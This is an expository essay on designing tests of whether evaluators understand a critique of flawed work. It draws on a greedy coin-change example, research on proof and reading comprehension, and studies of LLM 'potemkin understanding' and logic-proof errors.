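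A tester could adapt the method to flaws, although none of these studies did. The tester would give a model the task and the evaluator's explanation, but not the faulty program, and ask it to write a program with the fault described. The new program should fail on the same inputs and in the same way as the original. Given "The stored value starts at 0, so no negative number can replace it", the model should write code that returns 0 for the list [−3, −7] and 5 for [−3, 5]. Given "It doesn't handle negative numbers properly", it might write code that drops the minus signs and returns 7 for the first list. But starting at 0 is a common beginner's mistake, so a model might also produce it from the vague sentence, and the evaluator would get credit for the model's knowledge. The method would probably work better on unusual flaws.

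An explanation graded this way passes only if it leads to correct predictions about particular inputs. The main difference from a prediction task is that the model works out the predictions, so the evaluator never has to show that they could.

### Explaining a proof

Mathematics teachers can't run test cases on most proofs, so they have had to decide what else would show that a student has understood one. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) divides this understanding into seven parts. *Proof comprehension questions*, a University of Edinburgh blog post, lists all seven. The first three in the table below concern individual statements, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. The invented questions apply each part to the false proof that all horses are the same colour.

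| Part of the model | Example question about the horse proof |
| --- | --- |
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does the claim say about a group of one horse? |
| Logical status of statements and proof framework | Is "the first *n* horses share a colour" an assumption or a conclusion? |
| Justification of claims | Why are the two groups' colours supposed to match? |
| Summarising via high-level ideas | How is the argument supposed to work, in one sentence? |
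| Identifying modular structure | Which parts of the argument are sound on their own? |
| Transferring the ideas or methods to another context | Where does the similar proof about points on a line break? |
| Illustrating with examples | Which horses are in the two groups when there are three horses? |

In this model, summarising, transferring and illustrating with examples are separate parts of understanding, and none can replace the others. If that is right, an evaluator could do well on one and badly on another without either test being faulty. The mathematicians whom the researchers interviewed also mentioned recognising why the obvious approach to proving a theorem fails. This ability isn't among the seven, but it is the closest to understanding a critique.

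Mejia-Ramos and colleagues also worry that students may answer by matching symbols. When a proof depends on choosing a particular number *M*, they suggest giving students a poor choice of *M* and asking why the proof would then fail. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how this could work. It supposes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies the primes together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Memorising "multiply them and add 1" is easier than explaining why adding 2 wouldn't work. With the list 2, 3, 5, adding 2 gives 32, whose only prime factor is 2, which is on the list. Answering requires explaining a new case, so a lucky example or a memorised sentence is not enough.

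### How well summaries track other measures

Summaries are hard to mark consistently. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, therefore had experts compare summaries in pairs and pick the better one, instead of marking each against a scheme. A statistical model then scores the summaries so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one would beat the other. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a summary that scores 1 point higher should win about 73% of the time.

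Davies and two colleagues tested this on 143 students in a compulsory real analysis course. The students read a proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, which means that no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. The proof supposes that such a list exists and then constructs a number, *b*, that isn't on it. Students took a 12-question multiple-choice test on the proof and then summarised it in at most 40 words, with the proof still in front of them. The researchers set the limit partly because they feared that some students would otherwise nearly copy out the proof.

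Eleven judges, all doctoral students or recent graduates in mathematics, made 1,573 comparisons, typically taking about 22 seconds on each. The scores had a reliability of .86, where 1 is perfect, so the judges mostly valued the same things. They preferred summaries that mentioned *b* and explained the contradiction, and gave no clear credit for details such as the fact that there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1. They seem to have rewarded the links that make the proof work, which an own-words explanation is supposed to supply.

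But the scores were only weakly related to how the students performed elsewhere. They correlated at .28 with the multiple-choice test and at .23 with final course marks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the scores had in common with each measure, about 8% and 5%.

The multiple-choice test may partly explain the low correlations. Students averaged only 4.2 out of 12, and the test's internal consistency (alpha), which shows how far its questions measure the same thing, was .53. When its designers gave it to American students, alpha was above .7. The researchers therefore calculated the .28 from seven questions that went together better, with an alpha of .61. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives .28/√(.86 × .61), or about .39, which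 is higher but still modest. The same seven questions had a correlation of .55 with course marks, so they were reliable enough to detect a relationship. A poor multiple-choice test also can't explain the .23, because that figure doesn't involve the test.

The other reading is that summaries measure something different. This could be skill at writing mathematics or, consistent with the seven-part model, a part of understanding that the other tests miss. Davies and Jones (2021), in *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, interviewed mathematicians as they compared students' summaries and found that they often judged the work by the conventions of proof-writing. Some of the difference between high and low scores may therefore come from style. Course marks also reflect things that a summary doesn't, such as how much a student revised. However, Davies argues that proof comprehension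 is a single ability among early undergraduates, which makes it less likely that summaries measure a separate kind of understanding.

Davies could be right despite the low correlations, because each student wrote only one short summary. The .86 shows that the judges ranked these texts consistently, but a student who summarised this proof well might not summarise the next one well. If reliability across proofs were .4, for example, the corrected correlation with the multiple-choice test would be about .57 instead of .39. The researchers suggest having students summarise several proofs. An evaluator's single explanation of a single flaw has the same weakness, so a tester who relies on explanations should ask for more than one.

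## The view that a test is only as good as its fit to the errors people make

One could also hold that no task, whether it asks for a new case or an explanation, shows understanding by itself. A pass is evidence of understanding only if people who don't understand the flaw would have failed, and that depends on how they go wrong. Suppose a tester asks whether the greedy coin program fails on 10 when the coins are 1, 3 and 4. A correct "yes" is good evidence of understanding if most confused evaluators think the program fails only on 6, but almost no evidence if most of them think it fails on every large amount.

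### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this view precisely in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They note that teachers trust a good exam to show understanding, even though it covers only a tiny part of what a student could be asked. Their explanation is that people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haiku that are all wrong in the same way, so one or two of them are enough to reveal the mistake.

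In the formal version, *X* is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that classifies each string in *X* as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Only one interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of *S* is *c* itself. "Minimal" means that if the tester dropped any string from *S*, at least one misunderstanding in *H* would agree with *c* on all the remaining strings.

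Because the definition depends on *H*, a set of questions can be a keystone for one population and not for another. Any of the four tasks can be part of a keystone set, including requests for a definition or a new example.

### Three ways to misread the coin critique

The coin critique was that the program can leave remainders that need many small coins, and its example was 6, where 3+3 uses fewer coins than 4+1+1. Let *X* be the set of amounts payable with coins of 1, 3 and 4, and let an evaluator's interpretation be a prediction of whether the program fails for each amount in *X*. The table shows the correct predictions for four amounts, then the predictions from three invented but plausible misreadings, with wrong predictions in bold.

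| When the evaluator thinks the program fails | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whenever fewer coins would do (correct) | works | fails | works | fails |
| Whenever it pays two or more 1s | **fails** | fails | works | fails |
| On every amount above the largest coin | works | fails | **fails** | fails |
| Only when two equal coins would do and it uses more | works | fails | works | **works** |

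Asking about 6 is useless because everyone gets it right. Asking about 2 catches the evaluator who treats any 1s in the payment as a sign of error, since 1+1 is the best possible payment. Asking about 7 catches the one who distrusts every large amount, since the program pays 4+3, which is also the best possible. Asking about 10 catches the one who looks for equal pairs, since the payment the program misses is 4+3+3 rather than two equal coins. If these are the only misreadings in a population, 2, 7 and 10 form a keystone set for it. No two amounts would be enough, because with these coins no single amount catches more than one of the three.

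An evaluator who has merely noticed that the failures are 6, 10, 14 and so on would still answer all three questions correctly, along with every other question about these coins. Under the formal framework, this interpretation is correct, because the framework's criterion is only how someone sorts the members of *X*. To detect this misreading, the tester has to enlarge *X* by allowing other coins, for example by asking about 10 again after adding a coin worth 2, which stops the program from ever failing. The evaluator who distrusts every amount above the largest coin also gets this question wrong, so it can replace the one about 7. Three questions now rule out four misreadings.

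In practice, a tester never knows that the list is complete, and some people will guess (three yes-or-no guesses are all correct one time in eight). It is probably more useful to treat the fit between questions and errors as a matter of degree. Suppose that 90% of the evaluators who understand the flaw pass. If 90% of those who don't understand it fail, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 divided by 10, or 9. In another group, where most of the confusion comes from misreadings the tester never thought of, only 40% of those who don't understand the flaw might fail the same questions. The ratio would then be 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, hardly better than the invented figure for restatement in the first section.

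### Why a test for people may not work for AI

The test relies heavily on the assumption about human errors. The program either works or fails on each amount from 1 to 20, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, logically possible sets of predictions. Correct answers on 2, 7 and 10 leave 2^17, or 131,072, of these, and only one is right. With human evaluators, a tester can ignore nearly all the others because nobody would hold them. Nothing guarantees that an AI system's errors will be limited in the same way. A model might get 2, 7 and 10 right and then wrongly predict that the program fails on 8, which the program correctly pays with two 4s.

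Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with *c* on a human keystone set but differs from *c* somewhere else. They conclude that keystone questions for people are valid tests of models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. (Strictly, it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.) Either way, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same kind, but the score may not imply the other things people assume it does.

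*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined which wrong options models chose on multiple-choice questions that students had also answered. When the smallest Qwen model erred, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give about 33%. The models' errors therefore overlap with the students', but multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to finding errors that people don't make, because a model can't show a misunderstanding that isn't among the options.

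### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones in their search for potemkins. They reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku almost certainly understands what a haiku is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

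The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they judged whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In the generation task, they produced an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a strategy that is always best. In the editing task, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

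The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The failure rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled that figure. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, so doubling its error rate makes 1 equal to chance performance. This is defensible, but it makes the failure rate look higher than it was. A reader who skips the explanation will also conclude that the models got classification wrong most often, when they got it wrong least often.

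In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the lines didn't rhyme. It's hard to imagine a person doing all three.

Failure rates also differed widely between fields, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none on psychological biases. Some of the game theory prompts had many details to track. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and sometimes every number had to be different. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still lose track of the cells. About 80% of the editing answers also came from game theory, so the overall editing figure mostly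 describes that field.

The classification questions about biases had a different problem. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a given bias. Even the best models disagreed with the majority about 31% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably model error, but whether a stranger's complaint about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" has no definitive answer.

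### People can also define what they can't apply

The most serious objection is that definitions aren't a keystone for people either, because people can also repeat a definition without understanding it. An article published by AFT, an American teachers' union, describes a pupil who had memorised the sounds of the phrase "imaginary line" as a definition of the equator and wrote "managerie lion". A classmate who remembered the sounds more accurately could have written a perfect definition while knowing just as little about the equator. Older students do something similar when they memorise a formal definition in mathematics but still sort examples by how much they look like familiar ones.

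This objection weakens the experiment but not the framework. A gap between defining and using a concept counts as potemkin understanding only if people who can define the concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they picked those examples to make the point. If people who can define these concepts also misclassify 20% of the examples, most of the gap would show only that asking for a definition is a weak test. Proper exams may not be keystones either, since Queloz and Beckmann treat it as known that someone can get a perfect score without understanding.

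Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a single definition is a weak keystone, noting that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore also simulated larger keystone sets, which required a model to define a concept and then classify several examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then answered 10 more classification questions correctly. Enlarging the set helped only modestly. But 10 out of 10 is a harsh standard, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

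The result still gives testers reason to be wary of restatement, because an evaluator who can say what is wrong with a greedy method may be no better at recognising a case where it fails. It is weaker evidence that asking for a new failing case would be a good test, because the models produced correct examples 60% of the time and nobody knows how many of those successes reflected understanding.

### Errors that don't come from a fixed misunderstanding

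The framework assumes that everyone who takes a test has some interpretation, right or wrong, and applies it consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by asking models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them separately whether it was an example. They also doubled these scores, so the average of 0.22 across nine models means that the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, less than 2%.

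The researchers also had models write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade the answers. In one case, Claude had to say how two people were related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong. When a model disagrees with itself like this, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The method misses cases where both are wrong, so the researchers call the resulting rate, 0.62 after doubling, a lower bound on potemkin understanding. But some of the mistakes could be slips by a model that understands the topic, so the rate is only a lower bound on mistakes.

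Inconsistency is a bigger problem for this view than a strange but stable misunderstanding. A tester who discovers that a model always misreads critiques in a particular way can add a question that catches the error. But if the model's answer depends on how or when someone asks, there is no fixed interpretation to rule out, and one correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model will answer the same question correctly next time. Testers would need to repeat their questions in different forms.

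These failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the 32-concept experiment on current ones. The nearest later study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), compares how well models recognise what a person knows or believes with how well they apply that information, for example to predict what the person will do. The gap was large on one benchmark but varied with the model and the kind of reasoning. Worked examples or further training closed part of it. At least some of the failures therefore came from not using an ability that the model had or could easily acquire, so "potemkin" is a misleading name for them.

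### Models that can refute their own errors

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. The study gave models 300 problems in propositional logic, which deals with how statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if" follow from one another. Each proof step had to derive a statement from at most five earlier ones, and software checked whether the statement followed.

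The researchers took nine of the strongest models they tested, found their proofs with at least one invalid step, and picked one such step from each proof. They showed each step to the model that had written it and asked whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave suitable counterexamples. They also rated the errors as easy to spot, with an average rating below 2 for every model on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

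The errors were elementary. GPT-5.2, for example, concluded that B was true from the premise "A or B". When asked about this separately, it pointed out that A could be true and B false. Gemini 3.1 inferred "A" from "if A, then B" and "B", which is one of the best-known fallacies in logic. It may have confused the premise with a similar one that would have made the step valid, but many of its other errors can't be explained this way.

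Because the researchers asked only about invalid steps, a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. In a separate task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check 300 proofs, 53 of which contained a planted error. DeepSeek-V3, an older model that wasn't among the nine, rejected every proof. It was therefore right about all 53 faulty proofs, but found the error in only about 2% of them. The counterexamples make the result for the nine models convincing, because a valid step has no counterexample, and a model that rejects steps indiscriminately will eventually have to offer one that doesn't work.

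The checking task also provides a rare comparison of different tests on the same flaws. Models had to name the first faulty line and, if its conclusion didn't follow, give a counterexample. GPT-5.2 rejected 91% of the faulty proofs but located the error in only 64%, so judging it by its verdicts alone would have considerably overstated its ability. The researchers inspected a sample of the reports that named the right line, and most also described the error correctly and gave a valid counterexample. This suggests that, in this setting, a model that can locate a flaw can usually also explain it and construct a counterexample. However, the inspection was informal, and each step involved only a few short formulas, so a counterexample was far easier to find than an input that breaks a whole program.

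Arkoudas and Batzoglou summarise the conflict between a model's proofs and its later judgments in a stability index. The index is 1 − log(1 + 5*r*)/log 6, where *r* is the share of proofs that contain a step the model itself would reject. It is 1 when there are no conflicts and 0 when every proof has one. GPT-5.2 had conflicts in 58 of 300 proofs, so *r* is about 19% and the index is 0.62. The chance that one of its proofs will conflict with its own judgments is therefore about 19%, not the nearly 40% that the researchers infer from the index. The logarithm exaggerates small values of *r*, so the index, like the doubled classification rates, makes the problem look worse than the raw count does.

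They also say that a competent mathematician wouldn't make such blunders, but again give no human comparison. By their estimate, GPT-5.2 made a logical error in fewer than 1 in 100 lines of proof, and GPT-5 in about 4 in 100. People who write hundreds of lines of formal logic by hand surely make some slips they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out.

Whatever the human rate is, these errors don't fit the keystone framework well. The models didn't misunderstand "or" or "if", so a question about either word would have exposed nothing, and all nine would have passed a test made up of isolated steps. They made mistakes when they had to write a long proof. A tester who wants to know whether a model will catch a flaw in the middle of a long argument should therefore put the flaw there, since a correct answer about the flaw on its own is weak evidence that the model will.

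## Whether the answer can come from memory alone

People who test evaluators with new cases assume that remembering the critique isn't enough to answer the questions. One way to check is to let some evaluators look at the critique during the test. If a question needs only what the critique says, they should do much better than those who can't look. If looking makes no difference, something other than memory is limiting their scores. Reading researchers have made this comparison several times, though with texts on science or history instead of critiques.

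### Taking the test with the text in view

Guerrero and Wiley (2018), in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*, gave 96 undergraduates two texts each from a set of six, on subjects such as ice ages, food allergies and monetary policy. The texts were 650 to 1,000 words long and suited readers at the end of high school. Half the students then took a multiple-choice test from memory. The researchers let the other half keep the texts and encouraged their use.

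Half of the questions on each text were *text-based*, such as "What is the greenhouse effect?" The text stated the answers to these outright, or a reader could find them by searching for the question's words or a paraphrase. The rest were *inference* questions, which required students to combine separate parts of the text or apply it to a new situation. For example, students had to identify what could cause less solar radiation to reach the earth, and the right answer was the formation of more mountain ranges. The text says that snow and ice on mountaintops reflect solar energy back into space, but students had to work out what more mountains would do. The wrong options also used words from the texts, so matching words wasn't enough.

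Students who kept the texts scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on the text-based questions, which would put the average student with the text ahead of about 83% of those without it. On the inference questions, the two groups didn't differ reliably. The reported statistics are consistent with a benefit of up to about 0.4 standard deviations from having the text, but any benefit was much smaller than on the text-based questions.

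An evaluator who still has the critique can copy it when asked to restate it, so nearly everyone will pass and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. New-case questions look much better, because rereading the text didn't give students the answers. Still, the result doesn't show that the students who answered correctly had understood the text. Some may have guessed, and others may already have known about ice ages, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no group that took the test without reading.

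The same distinction applies to explanations, although nobody in this experiment wrote one. Asking why the work fails is a text-based question if the critique states the reason, and an inference question if it doesn't.

### Why easier texts gave a different result

Guerrero and Wiley also describe a 2007 experiment by Ozuru and colleagues that had a different result. Undergraduates read a science text written at a ninth-grade level, and they answered both kinds of question better when they could see the text during the test. Guerrero and Wiley think the difficulty of the text explains the conflict. They didn't vary difficulty themselves, and the studies they compared also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess, though a plausible one.

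A reader who finds a text easy may understand it well and have forgotten only the details. Suppose an evaluator knows what is wrong with the greedy coin program but can't remember whether the coins were 1, 3 and 4 or 1, 3 and 5. The program fails on 10 with the first set but works with the second, where it pays 5+5. If the critique is in view, the evaluator can look up the coins and work out the rest. Access to the text would then raise the evaluator's score even though nobody could answer the question by copying. A tester can avoid this problem by printing the coins and the program next to the question.

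Most critiques are much shorter than these science texts. An evaluator who knows the subject probably resembles Ozuru and colleagues' undergraduates, while one who lacks that knowledge is closer to Guerrero and Wiley's.

The format of the questions may matter too. In *Impact of text availability and question format on reading comprehension processes*, Vidal-Abarca, Serrano and colleagues (2017) repeatedly found that having the text helped junior high school students with open-ended questions but not with multiple-choice ones. This can't be a general rule, because Guerrero and Wiley's large effect came from multiple-choice questions. Where it does hold, it would be more of a problem for counterexample tasks, which are open-ended, than for prediction tasks, which usually offer a list of cases.

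A study with open-ended questions is more encouraging. In *Reading from multiple documents*, Cerdán, Máñez and Serrano-Mendizábal had 70 secondary school students read three short texts about witch-hunts in France, Navarre and Aragon. Seven questions, such as when the great era of witch-hunting took place, could be answered from a single text. The other four required students to connect the texts, for example by saying what the three cases had in common.

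| Questions | Score with the texts | Score without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer within one text | 82.6% | 60.7% |
| Answer spread across texts | 38.6% | 39.6% |

The students had everything they needed for the second kind of question in front of them, but it didn't help them. So someone who only searches a text can miss an answer even when the text contains all of it. Some of the low scores may come from students who stopped after finding one relevant point, since a full answer needed several. Cerdán and colleagues also note that weak readers are especially likely to answer by copying sentences from a text, a strategy that would earn full marks in a restatement task.

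### What a written explanation adds

Guerrero and Wiley's second experiment did involve explanations. Each of 48 students read two of the same texts and wrote, from memory, how the information had helped them understand the subject. Before writing, half also reread each text in segments, stopping at five points to explain aloud what they were thinking. All the students then took the test without the texts.

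Two raters sorted the written explanations into high and low quality. One poor explanation was that ice ages occur because of temperature changes and that the air is cold. A good one was that more carbon dioxide traps more radiation, which makes the earth hotter. Students who wrote better explanations scored higher on the inference questions but not on the text-based ones. This supports the view that explanations show understanding, because if a good explanation required only a good memory, its writer should have done better on the text-based questions too.

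It also complicates the distinction between explaining and restating. The raters asked whether an explanation gave an accurate account of the causes in the text, and didn't require the student to add anything. The good explanation of ice ages follows the text's sentences closely. Better inferences therefore went with something like a restatement, though students wrote it from memory and raters marked it for its causal links. A restatement under those conditions is probably better evidence of understanding than the first experiment suggests, but it is still weaker evidence than an explanation of something the critique left out.

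Explanation quality had a modest relationship with inference scores, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The researchers couldn't assign students to write well or badly, so better students may just have done better on both the explanations and the inference questions. A poor written explanation was also a weaker sign of poor inference among students who had explained the text aloud. Among students who wrote poor explanations, those who had explained the text aloud scored 0.89 standard deviations higher on inference questions than those who hadn't. Explaining aloud made no difference among students who wrote good explanations.

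When a text is easy, a test is less able to separate memory from understanding, because the same people tend to remember the text and understand it. Guerrero and Wiley cite a 2013 study by Hinze and colleagues in which undergraduates read texts written for middle school, and the quality of their explanations predicted their scores on both kinds of question.

A tester who wants evaluators to explain a flaw should take the critique away first. Gilliam, Magliano and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the format of the presentation of text*, were developing a test that analyses readers' answers to questions asked as they read. The answers best predicted comprehension when readers couldn't see the text while answering. Waiting a day before asking may also help. Wolfe and Bowdle note that the textbase fades from memory faster than the situation model, so evaluators who can still explain the flaw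 after a day are less likely to be repeating the critic's sentences. The flawed program should stay in view throughout, because the tester isn't checking whether evaluators have memorised it.

### What readers already know

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, changed the text rather than removing it. They first showed that junior high school students learned more from a biology text when it was better organised and explained more. In a second experiment, students read one of four versions of a text, which differed in how easily neighbouring sentences connected and how clearly everything fitted an overall theme. Long, Wilson and colleagues, in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, describe typical changes in this line of research, such as replacing pronouns with nouns, linking new concepts to familiar ones and adding headings.

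The students' scores depended on what the researchers measured. Free recall and text-based questions mainly reflected memory for the text. Inference questions, problem-solving questions and a key-word sorting task relied on understanding the subject.

According to Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), a summary of the study, the coherent text improved recall for all students. On the measures of understanding, it helped only those who knew little about the subject. Students who knew a lot did better with the least coherent version. McNamara and colleagues argue that the gaps in that version forced these students to work out the missing connections themselves, which readers without the background couldn't do.

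For the knowledgeable students, then, the change in wording improved memory but harmed understanding. A teacher who tested only recall would have given everyone the coherent version without noticing the harm.

The evidence for the reversal is shaky. Long and colleagues point out that in McNamara's experiments, coherence sometimes made no difference to understanding and sometimes mattered only for the knowledgeable readers. A later study of 511 high school students, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, found in preliminary analyses that coherence had no overall effect on comprehension. The reversal could still be real, because an effect that helps some readers and hurts others can average out to nothing. But it would be rash to leave gaps in critiques on this evidence.

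The importance of prior knowledge is much better established, and the study of 511 students found strong effects. This is a problem for new-case questions because an experienced programmer may predict where a greedy program fails without understanding the critique. In *Comparing Comprehension Measured by Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Questions*, Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2013) asked the same questions in both formats. Multiple-choice scores correlated with readers' prior knowledge of the subject, while open-ended scores correlated with how well readers had explained the text to themselves as they read. A prediction task with a list of options is therefore probably more vulnerable to this problem than a counterexample task. If the tester wants to know what the critique contributed, the simplest precaution is to ask a similar question before the evaluator reads it.

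Prior knowledge can also fail to show up in a memory test. Long and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read a *Star Trek* story and later tried to recognise sentences from it. Those who knew a lot about *Star Trek* were no better at recognising the sentences than those who knew little, although they more often reported recollecting them vividly. Asking evaluators which points a critique made could likewise fail to distinguish experts from novices.

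### How a new case turns back into recall

A tester who tries to use new cases can still end up testing memory, most obviously by asking about a case already in the critique, such as the amount 6 in the coin critique. This mistake is easier to make with a long critique that has a dozen examples than with a two-sentence one.

A general description of the failing cases causes the same problem. If a critique of the code for finding the largest number says that it fails whenever every number is negative, an evaluator can offer −3, −7 as a failing case without looking at the code. Under a rule based on Guerrero and Wiley's definition of a text-based question, **the tester drops any question whose answer someone could find by searching the critique for its words or a paraphrase, and counts a general description of the failing cases as an answer.** The drawback is that a more complete critique leaves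 fewer new-case questions, and with a very complete one, the tester may have to use a transfer task.

A case can also look new when only its surface has changed. Coins of 10, 30 and 40 and an amount of 60 don't appear in the coin critique, but they are the critic's example with a zero added to each number. An evaluator might add the zeros because they see that only the proportions matter, or because it is an easy way to make the example look different. **A new question is worth keeping only if the critique's answer, copied onto it, is wrong.** Coins of 1, 3 and 5 and an amount of 6 look much more like the original, yet they make a better question. Someone who remembers that "6 fails" will get it wrong, because the program now pays 5+1, which is as good as 3+3.

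In a counterexample task, the evaluator chooses the case, so the tester has to restrict the answer instead. The critic's better payment was 3+3, which uses two equal coins. The tester could ask for a failing case in which every best payment uses at least two different coins, which rules out scaled-up versions of the critic's example. Coins of 1, 5, 6 and 9 and an amount of 11 would work, because the program pays 9+1+1 when 6+5 is enough.

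The third leak comes from practice rather than from the critique. An evaluator may have learned a recipe for breaking the coin program, which fails whenever the coins are 1, *k* and *k* + 1 and the amount is 2*k*, for any whole number *k* from 3 upward. The program pays one coin of *k* + 1 and then *k* − 1 ones, which makes *k* coins, when two coins of *k* would do. Setting *k* = 3 gives the critic's example, and *k* = 50 gives coins of 1, 50 and 51 and an amount of 100. An evaluator who knows the recipe can produce any number of failing cases without knowing why they fail.

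Research on practice suggests that this kind of success is fragile. Wolfe and Bowdle review studies, mostly in mathematics, in which students practised one type of problem at a time or several types mixed together. Students who practised one type at a time did well on the problems they were practising, but those who practised a mix did better on new kinds of problem and after delays of a week or more. Wolfe and Bowdle compare what students gained from practising one type at a time to a textbase. The studies were about teaching, but they imply that a run of similar questions will make evaluators look better than they are.

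Testers should find out what method evaluators have practised and include questions on which it gives the wrong answer. Suppose evaluators have practised doubling the middle coin, and the tester names the coins and asks whether any amount makes the program fail. With coins of 1, 5 and 8, doubling the middle coin gives 10, which is correct. With coins of 1, 5 and 9, it also gives 10, but the program pays 9+1, which is just as good as 5+5. The program never fails with these coins, so an evaluator who relies on doubling will answer 10 both times and be wrong the second time.

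### What a direct test would need

A critique differs from a text about volcanoes in ways that could matter. It is usually short enough to remember, it makes a claim that may be false, and the evaluator can often check it against the work. Applying the results to evaluators is therefore an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one for restatement, because restating a critique tests little besides memory when the critique is out of view and almost nothing when it is in view.

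A direct test would use several flawed programs or arguments, each with a correct critique. The researchers would randomly assign people to read the critique and keep it, read it and hand it back, or never see it. The last group would show how many people can answer from what they already know. Each person should get only one kind of task on each flaw, because finding a failing case may teach people something that improves their next explanation. In their first experiment, Guerrero and Wiley assigned each student to only one condition for a similar reason.

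It is harder to find people who remember a critique without understanding it. Researchers could have one group memorise the critique until they could recite it, and have another work through the program with a teacher. Some of the memorisers would come to understand the flaw anyway, just as students in Schmalhofer and Glavanov's experiment learned some of a programming language from its manual even though they expected only to summarise it. The memorisers' pass rate would then be higher than memory alone could produce. To correct for this, the researchers would need another measure of understanding besides the four tasks, such as a long interview or a request to repair the program.

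The study would also have to be fairly large. If 10 out of 100 memorisers construct a failing case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. Even if exactly 70% of the people who understand the flaw can construct one, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 4 to nearly 13.

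## Whether the right answer can be reached without understanding

An evaluator who can't copy the answer from the critique may still guess it. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy program fails on 24 of the amounts from 1 to 100, so a random guess in that range has about a one-in-four chance of finding a failing case. Ten independent guesses would include at least one failing amount about 94% of the time. The evaluator could also add 4s to the critic's example of 6, which always gives another failure.

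If the task is only to name another failing amount, 24% of people who don't understand the flaw will pass by guessing. Even if everyone who understood it passed, the likelihood ratio would be only about 4. Guessing is harder if the evaluator must also choose the coins. The program never fails with 19 of the 36 sets made up of a 1 and two different larger coins worth at most 10, so more than half the time, someone who picks one of these sets at random will have no failing amount to name.

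### Chance in prediction tasks

In a prediction task, the tester picks the cases, and a careless choice can reward an evaluator who gives the same answer every time. If every amount on the list fails, someone who always answers "fails" gets full marks. Drawing the amounts at random from the first 100 doesn't solve the problem, because 76 of them work and always answering "works" would score about 76%. If the list has equal numbers of amounts that work and amounts that fail, both strategies get half marks.

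The chance of guessing a whole list falls quickly as it gets longer. With eight yes-or-no questions, a guesser gets all of them right once in 256 attempts, and at least seven right about 3.5% of the time. Suppose that people who understand the flaw still slip on one question in ten. Only 43% of them would get a perfect score, but 81% would get seven or more. A pass mark of seven therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. Demanding all eight would raise it to 110, but would fail more than half of the people who understand. The tester also shouldn't reveal that exactly four of the cases fail, since a guesser who knew that would get a perfect score once in 70 attempts. (All of this is about blind guessing. A longer list doesn't by itself catch a consistent misreading.)

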